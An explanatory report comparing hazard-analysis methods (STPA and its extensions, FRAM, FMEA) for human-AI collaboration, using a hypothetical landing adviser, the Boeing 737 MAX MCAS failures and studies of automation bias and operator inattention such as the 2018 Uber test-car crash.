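| Not given | The controller does not move an aircraft up the order when it has declared a fuel emergency and could land sooner | Too little fuel |
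| Given | The controller accepts a proposed order when it puts a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one | Too little separation |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The controller accepts a proposed order after the gap it relies on has closed | Too little separation |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller keeps an aircraft in a holding pattern when it has only enough fuel left for the approach | Too little fuel |

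Each entry states the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because accepting a proposal is usually safe. These must be the actual conditions. A mistaken belief, such as "the controller wrongly believes the gap is still open", is a possible cause and belongs in the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst still has to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe.

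STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst must also list an unsafe command even if a safeguard or an alert pilot would probably catch the mistake. The FAA, by contrast, lets an applicant rate a failure as less severe by relying on the crew's response.

In the fourth step, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could happen. Equipment may fail, the rules for making the decision may be poor, or the decision-maker may have an inaccurate model of the situation. The analyst also considers how a safe command could fail to take effect, for example because another transmission blocks the controller's instruction to a crew.

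In the table's third entry, the controller accepts an order too late. This can happen even when the controller is careful and the adviser works exactly as specified. Suppose the controller needs 20 seconds to check a proposed order, but the adviser recalculates every 10 seconds and small changes in arrival times often alter the result. The controller starts checking one order, sees another appear, and starts again. Eventually they accept an order whose gap closed while they were comparing versions.

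*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) identifies almost the same scenario in a design where one operator approves or rejects plans for a group of drones. The software could revise a plan so often that the operator never finished reviewing it. The paper derives a requirement that the system must not update plans so constantly that the operator cannot respond.

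For the landing adviser, the requirement might be that a proposed order stays on the screen for at least 30 seconds unless it becomes unsafe, when the adviser must withdraw it and alert the controller. Engineers could test this on recorded traffic before the adviser enters service. But an aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers more than a nautical mile in 30 seconds, so the requirement creates a new danger that the order on the screen will be out of date. The analyst then has to ask how the adviser would detect that an order had become unsafe, and what would happen if it failed to. Johnson and colleagues say that analysts must likewise use STPA to examine design changes in general.

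### Why an unsafe action can seem right

When the decision-maker is a person, the analyst has to explain why they might choose an unsafe action. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that the original STPA method needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. France (2017) then developed an extension called STPA-Engineering for Humans. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, demonstrated it on the crash of Air France Flight 447, looking at how pilots control pitch when recovering from a stall.

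*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) summarises the extension's three questions: how did the person choose the action, what did they believe about the system, and how did they come to believe it?

Suppose the air traffic controller leaves an aircraft with a fuel emergency in fourth place because they are busy and the adviser's proposed order looks reasonable. They believe the order already reflects the emergency, because on earlier shifts an assistant typed emergencies into the system and the order changed each time. Today there is no assistant, and the screen looks the same as it would if the emergency had been entered.

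The three answers lead to different remedies. The airport could reduce the controller's workload or make somebody responsible for entering emergencies. The designers could display the emergencies the adviser has used in its calculation, which would correct the false belief directly. An analyst using human reliability analysis could raise the error probability to allow for time pressure and poor feedback, but would still have to find out what information was missing.

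*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness to describe how beliefs change. In this model, a person has to perceive information, understand it, and project what will happen next. The controller might not notice that the proposed order has changed, might notice but misunderstand the reason, or might understand the reason but misjudge how quickly a gap will close.

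Designers don't always have to correct a false belief, because they can sometimes make it harmless. Thomas (2018) discusses a car gear lever that the US road safety regulator found unintuitive and poor at showing drivers which gear they had selected. A driver could get out believing that the car was in Park when it wasn't. The Audi A8 had a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out.

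France used the extension to compare how four versions of an automated parking system, each with a different level of automation, would be likely to affect the driver's behaviour. Designers could make the same comparison for the landing adviser before choosing how much authority to give it. In EUROCONTROL's runway prototype, a new order took effect unless the controller intervened. If the adviser worked the same way, the unsafe action would be failing to reject a bad order.

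### Coordination and teams

Standard STPA mostly examines one command at a time, but two individually reasonable actions can be unsafe together. Suppose one air traffic controller accepts the adviser's new order while a colleague keeps directing aircraft by the old one. Either order would be safe if both controllers followed it.

Kopeikin (2024) developed a version of STPA called STPA-Teaming to find unsafe combinations of actions. The analyst looks for gaps, where nobody is responsible for a task, and overlaps, where more than one decision-maker is, as well as transfers of authority and mismatches in who has it. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten commands that people or machines can each either give or withhold produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before considering timing. To keep the number manageable, Kopeikin uses an algorithm that starts from broad groups of actions. In a case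 study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the method revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not found. This is encouraging, but the method's developer did the analysis.

In another version, STPA-Coordination, the analyst works through nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for teams of people and autonomous systems. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a Norwegian military course in which operators managed up to three drones and took turns in two roles.

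The operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, particularly while switching roles. Alerts such as "new detection" could overwhelm them, and they were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise. Stensrud and colleagues proposed clearer displays of authority and more training in changing scenarios. However, observers on the course had already noticed coordination problems, which prompted the analysis. The study therefore shows that the method can organise known problems and turn them into requirements, but gives less evidence about whether it would have predicted them.

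### FRAM and normal variation

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variations in work can combine to produce an unexpected result. The analyst first describes the work as a set of functions, such as "report fuel" or "choose landing order". Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, the time available, and the controls on it, such as a procedure. The output of one function can supply any of the other five aspects of another function, and these links form a network.

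The analyst then considers how each output normally varies, for example by being early, late or imprecise, and follows the effects through the network. Perhaps a flight crew reports its fuel a minute late because it is busy avoiding a storm. The controller, also busy because of the storm, checks the proposed order more quickly than usual. The adviser's weather data is a few minutes old. Any one of these variations would usually make little difference, because the rest of the system would compensate for it. Here the storm causes all three, and the controller accepts an order that leaves the aircraft waiting too long.

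An STPA analyst could reach the same scenario by starting from the unsafe acceptance and working backwards. A FRAM analyst starts from how people usually do the work, including the shortcuts and adjustments that normally make it succeed, which helps to identify what a new machine might disrupt. For instance, if controllers call a colleague whenever a crew sounds worried, an automated adviser that takes over the colleague's job also removes a check that appears in no procedure.

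Nobody has worked with a system before it enters service, so the analyst has to study the existing job and estimate how people will adapt. FRAM also does not normally produce a probability, and a large FRAM network can be hard to read.

### Paired loops for human and machine

Larwood and colleagues propose a narrower method that concentrates on the points where information passes between a person and an AI system. It builds on earlier work that represents each as repeating a four-stage loop: observe, orient, decide and act. The adviser collects traffic data, assesses the situation, chooses an order and displays it. The controller observes the display along with everything else, makes sense of it, decides whether to use the order, and instructs the crews. The two loops can run at very different speeds, as they did when the adviser produced new orders faster than the controller could check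 them.

The analysis has five steps. The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes of a diagram, then marks each point where one passes information to the other. Next, the analyst checks each point against a general list of possible failures and rewrites the relevant ones in terms of the actual system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

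The general list comes from looking at each exchange in more than one way. For the person, the analyst asks whether they use the output as the designer intended, or instead misuse, abuse or ignore it. For the machine, there are six topics:

- Accuracy is how often the output is acceptable, including for particular groups of cases. If 1 landing request in 500 is an emergency and the adviser handles all the emergencies badly and everything else well, it is still right 99.8% of the time.
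- Bias is a persistent pattern in the unacceptable outputs, such as always placing small aircraft too late.
- Variability is whether the same input produces different outputs.
- Stability is whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.
- Uncertainty is how the system handles unreliable inputs and reports its own confidence.
- Robustness is whether performance declines gradually near the limits of the conditions the system was designed for.

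Larwood and colleagues identify three failures that could occur when the controller sees the proposed order. The order may change too often, be incomprehensible, or take too long to understand. They then trace the causes and effects of an incomprehensible order. The causes could include data near the limits of what the adviser was designed for, or an order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. The immediate effect is that the controller gets no benefit from the adviser when they need it. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the adviser altogether or accept its orders without understanding them.

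These two reactions need different remedies from the original fault. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the adviser nears the limits of its design conditions, though they acknowledge that this could be difficult to detect. For the controller, they suggest training, clearer explanations, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how often people accept the adviser's recommendations. They also describe hysteresis, a way to stop an output from flickering. For example, the landing adviser might replace the old landing order only if a new one saves at least two minutes of total delay, so a difference of a few seconds would not change the screen.

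The method would be easy to use early in a design because the analyst needs only an outline of who does what. But Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing the effects, and they illustrate the method on an imaginary system. It is not yet known whether the method finds hazards that experienced engineers would otherwise miss.

### What an FMEA of the adviser would list

A component-level FMEA of the same adviser would start from its parts. Some of the rows might look like this.

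| Component | Failure | Effect on the adviser | Effect on the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data link | Stops | Cannot update the order | Controller plans landings unaided |
| Radar data link | Delivers old positions | Proposes an unsuitable order | Controller must notice and reject it |
| Planning software | Crashes | Proposes nothing | Controller plans landings unaided |
| Display | Freezes | Continues to show an old order | Controller may accept it |

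The FMEA clearly sets out these real hazards. Engineers can assign a failure rate to the data link and decide whether it needs a backup. An STPA analyst might also identify the frozen display as one reason for accepting an order too late, but would not normally estimate how often the display freezes.

The table has no row for an adviser that changes its proposal every 10 seconds, because no component has failed. The analyst could add "changes proposal too often" as a failure of the planning function, but only after recognising it as a problem. The missing link between the crew's emergency call and the adviser would also be hard to find, because a list of parts doesn't include connections that nobody designed.

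An FMEA team may also underrate the outcome "controller plans landings unaided", because controllers do that today. After several years with the adviser, they may be slower at it, and the adviser may fail during the busiest hour of the day. The team could allow for this in the severity score, but they would need to consider how the controller had changed as well as what had broken.

### The costs of looking for interactions

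An STPA can produce so much material that a team with limited time has to decide where to stop. Johnson and colleagues identified 130 scenarios from a simplified model of their drone system, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions that the designers still had to answer. Stoll's thesis lists the unsafe control actions for the launch phase of one uncrewed aircraft in thirteen tables, and its appendix gives detailed scenarios for only the first six actions.

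STPA gives little help with that decision because it does not rank scenarios by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so giving them a probability of failure would be misleading. They suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. The analyst can do this because STPA links every unsafe control action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. For the landing adviser, though, nearly every scenario leads to the same loss, a fatal accident. The team would still have to judge whether a constantly changing order is more urgent than a blocked radio call, and without a stated likelihood they could easily leave that judgement unrecorded.

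A manufacturer also can't use an STPA by itself to show that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Stoll sees the methods as complementary, with STPA supplying a fuller set of scenarios for analysts to quantify by other means. This works well for scenarios involving equipment failures. For the controller who trusts an order because an assistant used to enter the emergencies, the analyst would have to rely on uncertain estimates from human reliability analysis or remove the cause without knowing how common it is.

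Thomas (2020) says in *STPA Introduction* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient in STPA. Leveson and Thomas nevertheless report that STPA has taken much less time and money in comparisons with older methods, though they are promoting their own method. The time and money needed presumably depend on how experienced the team is and how far it pursues each scenario.

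Finally, the results depend on what the analyst puts in the model. Stoll accepts that a control structure may not match the real system, but points out that engineers using other methods also rely on a model, often one that is only in their heads. Once the model is on paper, colleagues can correct it. That is a good reason to show the diagram to the people who do the job, since other engineers may share the analyst's misunderstandings. If nobody mentions the assistant who types in the emergencies, the assistant will not appear in the diagram, and the analyst will have no reason to ask what happens when the assistant is absent. A control structure also usually leaves out physical relationships, such as two cables close enough for one fire to destroy both, so engineers still need other methods to find those.

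## What did the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment miss, and why?

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered this hazard before the aircraft entered service and classified it as major, two classes below catastrophic.

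Three official inquiries published findings in autumn 2019. The NTSB examined the assumptions in Boeing's assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA set up with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) investigated the Lion Air crash, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives the fullest account of how the crews responded.

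### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the nose-up tendency. According to KNKT, the aircraft needed MCAS to meet the rules on how the controls feel near a stall, and to handle enough like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

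MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots trim the aircraft by moving the same surface with switches on the control wheel, which relieves a steady force on the control column. MCAS moved it to lower the nose when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a false reading from that sensor could trigger it.

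The pilots could stop the movement with their trim switches, but this also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, so partial corrections left the aircraft further out of trim each time. For example, if MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5° and the pilots moved it back by only 2° each time, it would be 3° out of position after six rounds.

Some of the pilots' natural reactions did not help. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this did not work while MCAS was operating. A short press of the trim switch reset MCAS without fully undoing its last movement of the stabiliser. To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to disconnect the electric trim with a pair of cutout switches and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

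### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing's functional hazard assessment included the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. In normal flight, Boeing classified this as major, and the NTSB lists four assumptions that it used in the assessment:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
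- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, for instance by trimming.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing made the same assumptions about flight controls on all its models, consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so it would move it only about 1.1° in that time, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. The panel found no studies to support the FAA guidance from which these times came.

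Boeing then had pilots try the failure in an engineering simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and see the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test therefore omitted warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading would set off on a real flight. These were the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

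Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with unintended MCAS activation, so it classified the condition as less than hazardous. It had to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis and a fault tree only for hazardous or catastrophic conditions, and it did not produce a fault tree for unintended activation. It therefore skipped the analysis most likely to show what pilots would have to handle. KNKT argues that a failure mode and effects analysis would have revealed the dependence on a single sensor.

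Boeing studied failures of the angle-of-attack sensors separately. It analyzed the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading, and found that this could be catastrophic but was extremely unlikely. Because the worst case was already catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that this hid the effects of a single false reading, which was much more likely than the worst case and which MCAS had made more dangerous.

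The rules for modified aircraft made it easier to miss how the old sensors could affect the new MCAS function. They focused assessments on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell into neither group. The panel recommended that assessments also cover areas "affecting a change".

### Three flights with a false reading

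| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | About 21° | Trimmed against MCAS, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 21° | Trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, but did not use the cutout switches | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Used the cutout switches, but later apparently restored electric trim | Crashed |

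The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. On the first, the stick shaker started just after take-off and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain saw that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain eventually noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. When he turned the electric trim back on, the movement returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and left it off.

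According to KNKT, this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution, so their recovery only weakly supports Boeing's assumptions.

The captain on the next morning's flight pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had finished moving the stabiliser, about ten seconds after it began. He then countered MCAS repeatedly while the first officer worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. When he handed over control, he did not explain how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude.

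Both Lion Air crews reacted as quickly as Boeing had assumed, if pulling on the column counts as a reaction. But they did not consistently take the next step Boeing expected, which was to trim until no force remained on the column.

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. After the first crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew used the switches after the first few MCAS activations, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The preliminary findings indicate that the crew could not get manual trim to work. About 32 seconds before impact,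 the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests somebody had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

The pilots had to know about the cutout switches and also trim the aircraft before using them, or they could be left with a wheel they could not turn. The panel found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel, so it would not have revealed this problem.

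### Three separate errors

Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to undo each stabilizer movement completely before the next one. This assumption was wrong. The danger came from crews who responded to each activation but only partly reversed it, so the movements accumulated. An assessor who doubled the assumed reaction time could still have missed this.

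Boeing also chose the wrong test condition, a cockpit that was normal except for the moving stabiliser. Even if pilots could reliably handle that, the test would reveal little about how they would manage with the stick shaker going and their instruments disagreeing. These warnings led the Lion Air crews to work on an airspeed problem. KNKT also thinks the noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing was relying on. Engineers already knew that a bad sensor would cause the warnings, and the existing rules called for an analysis of the crew's warning cues. Boeing could have run a more realistic test without inventing a new method, although the choice of test pilots would still have affected the result.

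The third error was that Boeing did not properly revisit the analysis when the design changed. Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds and limited each stabiliser movement to 0.6°. In March 2016, it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°, because flight tests had shown that the stabiliser needed to move further at those speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it the full distance.

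The change also made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. At 0.27° per second, a movement of 0.6° ends after about two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilots to have responded. A movement of 2.5° takes about nine seconds, so the revised design relied on the pilots to limit the upset, which the original design had done by itself.

The inquiries disagree about how Boeing checked the new version. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change and that Boeing kept the classification. KNKT says the simulator tests went only to 0.6°, not the full 2.5°. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS version after the one with only high-speed settings. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment.

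Correcting only one of these errors might not have exposed the hazard. In a test, pilots might have coped with all the warnings if MCAS moved the stabiliser by only 0.6°, or with the full 2.5° movement if they had nothing else to diagnose. The assessors needed to test a crew on the final design with a faulty sensor, and let the fault continue after the crew's first correction.

### Would a better method have prevented the crashes?

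*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash and concluded that it would not have happened without causes outside Boeing.

Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash. A repair company had most likely calibrated the replacement sensor wrongly, leaving it 21° out. The engineer who fitted it said that it had passed the installation test, but he did not record the readings, and the photographs he gave investigators as evidence were of another aircraft. A later trial showed that the test should have detected the error. After the first flight with the new sensor, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude problems but did not mention the stick shaker or using the cutout switches. The sensor was still faulty when the next crew took off.

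Training and documentation also mattered. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the crew manual, arguing that it worked automatically in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. But that procedure described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started. KNKT also found that the accident aircraft lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, which should have been available. The alert might have helped the crew and the mechanics identify the fault.

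The FAA did not provide an effective independent check. It had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, while its own office overseeing the company had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS was scattered across several documents and that the FAA did not know enough about the function to judge Boeing's proposals. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the regulator. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

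These factors help explain why the Lion Air aircraft crashed when it did. They are less convincing as an alternative to the design explanation, because the Ethiopian aircraft belonged to a different airline and its crew had been told about the cutout switches. A design also has to tolerate some poor repairs and confused crews, and occasional bad sensors were foreseeable. Boeing's records showed 25 stick shaker activations on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures.

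STPA would probably have helped, because an analyst using it would have had to ask when a nose-down command is unsafe and what could cause MCAS to give one. Some regulators believe it would have caught the problem. But an STPA of the original high-speed version would not have covered the final design unless Boeing had updated the analysis after MCAS changed in 2016. The panel also reported a perception that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document designs it had already chosen, in which case identifying more hazards might not have changed the design.

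Even a stricter rating of hazardous might not have ruled out a single sensor. KNKT argues that this rating would generally have meant using two. But 25 events in 240 million hours is about one per 10 million hours, roughly the limit for a hazardous condition, so a manufacturer might have argued that one sensor was good enough. KNKT calculates a higher rate for the MAX, one failure per million sensor hours, but bases it on the Lion Air failure alone. Only a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor regardless of its failure rate, and to reach that rating Boeing would have had to accept that an ordinary crew might not recover.

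The older methods could have found the hazard if Boeing had applied them to the final design with realistic assumptions. In its instructions for safe design, Boeing told engineers to consider removing a hazard, or adding design features and warnings, before relying on pilots. The most plausible way to prevent both crashes was therefore to combine a realistic test, an updated analysis and a reviewer with enough information and independence to insist on a change.

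### What changed afterwards

In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots on the MAX, taking account of every alert that could accompany a failure;
- require the same of manufacturers of other large aircraft certified in the United States;
- notify foreign regulators of the problem;
- develop tools and methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
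- write those tools into its rules and guidance;
- develop design standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts sound together;
- require manufacturers to install such systems.

In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that the process used to approve MCAS was still in use for other aircraft. He added that the Indonesian investigators had repeated the seven recommendations and made 25 of their own.

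Boeing first revised the MAX's software to make MCAS less vulnerable to false readings, limit it to one activation for each high-angle event, and ensure that pilots could always overcome it with the column alone. The FAA appointed an independent team of specialists to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). It allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

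It is less clear whether the response to the wider recommendations is complete. In September 2020, with work still under way, the NTSB judged the proposed changes to MAX pilot procedures "generally consistent with the intent" of one recommendation and the expanded safety assessments "positive progress" on another, according to Arkansas Online's *Safety board backs FAA on Max fixes*. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of guidance last updated in September 2025, has no title devoted to tools for testing assumptions about pilots. However, the list may be out of date, because it still includes system safety guidance that the FAA replaced in 2024.

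Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how those systems can fail. This requirement directly addresses the problem that information about MCAS was scattered or withheld. The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which new large aircraft would need an alerting system that helps pilots prioritise their actions.

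Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting certification as that deadline approached. Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had already applied for certification. In exchange, it required Boeing to give the MAX an additional source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. These changes address the failure in the two crashes, but they would help a crew facing an unfamiliar combination of warnings less than a full alerting system would.

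The FAA did not revise its system safety rule and guidance until 2024, although the previous guidance dated from 1988 and an advisory group had recommended changes in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had called the old guidance "geriatric". Much of the new rule concerns hidden equipment failures, which were not the main problem with MCAS. The new guidance on crew responses is more relevant, particularly the question of what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. For MCAS, the correct answer would have been the loss of the aircraft. But the severity class can still depend on a judgement that the crew will respond.

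In September 2025, the FAA also allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken over in 2019. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, but issuing them does not involve reviewing the assumptions behind that design.

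## Which failures of collaboration do these methods tend to miss?

Boeing had the right hazard on its list but misjudged how pilots would respond. In other accidents, assessors never listed the dangerous behaviour because nothing in their method prompted them to. Six kinds of collaboration failure recur in accident investigations and experiments: automation bias, inattention, mode confusion, sudden return of control, loss of skill, and changed use. These overlap, and researchers group them differently. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) sorts the literature into a different set of six, which includes unclear accountability and anxiety about AI. The review has no new data, but it notes that a remedy for one failure can worsen another. A detailed explanation meant to help a doctor judge an AI's advice may tire the doctor into accepting the advice.

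### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence themselves. The absence of a warning can mislead as easily as bad advice, because a person who expects the system to report problems may stop looking for them.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people respond to events that an automated monitor misses. Students did a simplified flying task that included watching gauges, and some of them had a monitor that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the monitor missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no monitor and faced the same events.

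Suppose a monitor like this misses 1 event in 100. A fault tree that treated the monitor and the person as independent would multiply 0.01 by the 3% of events that people miss unaided, giving 3 missed events in 10,000. But the students missed 41% of the events that the monitor missed, so the figure is 0.01 × 0.41, or 41 in 10,000. The assessment would understate the risk by a factor of about fourteen. The monitor would still help, because people working without it would miss 300 in 10,000. If it missed more than about 7 events in 100, the students would do better without it.

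The mistake is hard to see because each number in the tree is accurate on its own. Common mode analysis might not catch it either, since the monitor and the gauges may not share any equipment. An analyst who applied a dependence formula would have to guess how strongly this monitor affects this operator.

Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong automated advice but does not eliminate it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

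Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the effect either. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. They worked through six cases with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Doctors who received sound advice throughout had an average diagnostic score of 85%, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

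GPT-4o is now well behind the best systems, so the trial is of little use for estimating how often a current model would mislead a doctor. It is better evidence of what doctors do when a model is wrong. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to recognise.

### Inattention in supervisors of reliable automation

People monitoring a machine tend to pay less attention as it becomes more reliable, because they have less to do and less reason to expect trouble. Suppose the operator of a test car must intervene once every 1,000 miles to prevent a crash, and fails to do so 1 time in 100. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, but the less attentive operator now fails to intervene 1 time in 5, the car crashes once every 50,000 miles.

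On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency when it could no longer avoid a crash, and relied on the human operator to act. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. An NTSB investigator quoted in Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, said the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down for the last time six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it.

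The operator of the Uber test car had completed three weeks of training and had travelled the route 73 times in automatic mode. Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in automatic mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. This record gave the operator little reason to expect her car to hit somebody.

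The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in almost ten seconds at its original speed of 45 mph. This estimate is generous because the officer was driving slowly and knew somebody would be there, but even half that time would have been useful.

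Volvo's automatic braking could have been a second safeguard. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving.

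Uber also had a policy of spot-checking its operators, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company could not produce records showing whether it had checked for phone use. So Uber had assumed, without good evidence, that the operator would watch the road and that supervisors would notice if she did not.

The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor in the Uber crash. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so the case is weak evidence about what a careful team would have missed. Still, a careful team could easily write "operator monitors the road and brakes" in the safeguards column of a HAZOP worksheet, and the worksheet would not prompt them to ask whether the operator would still be watching on the 74th trip.

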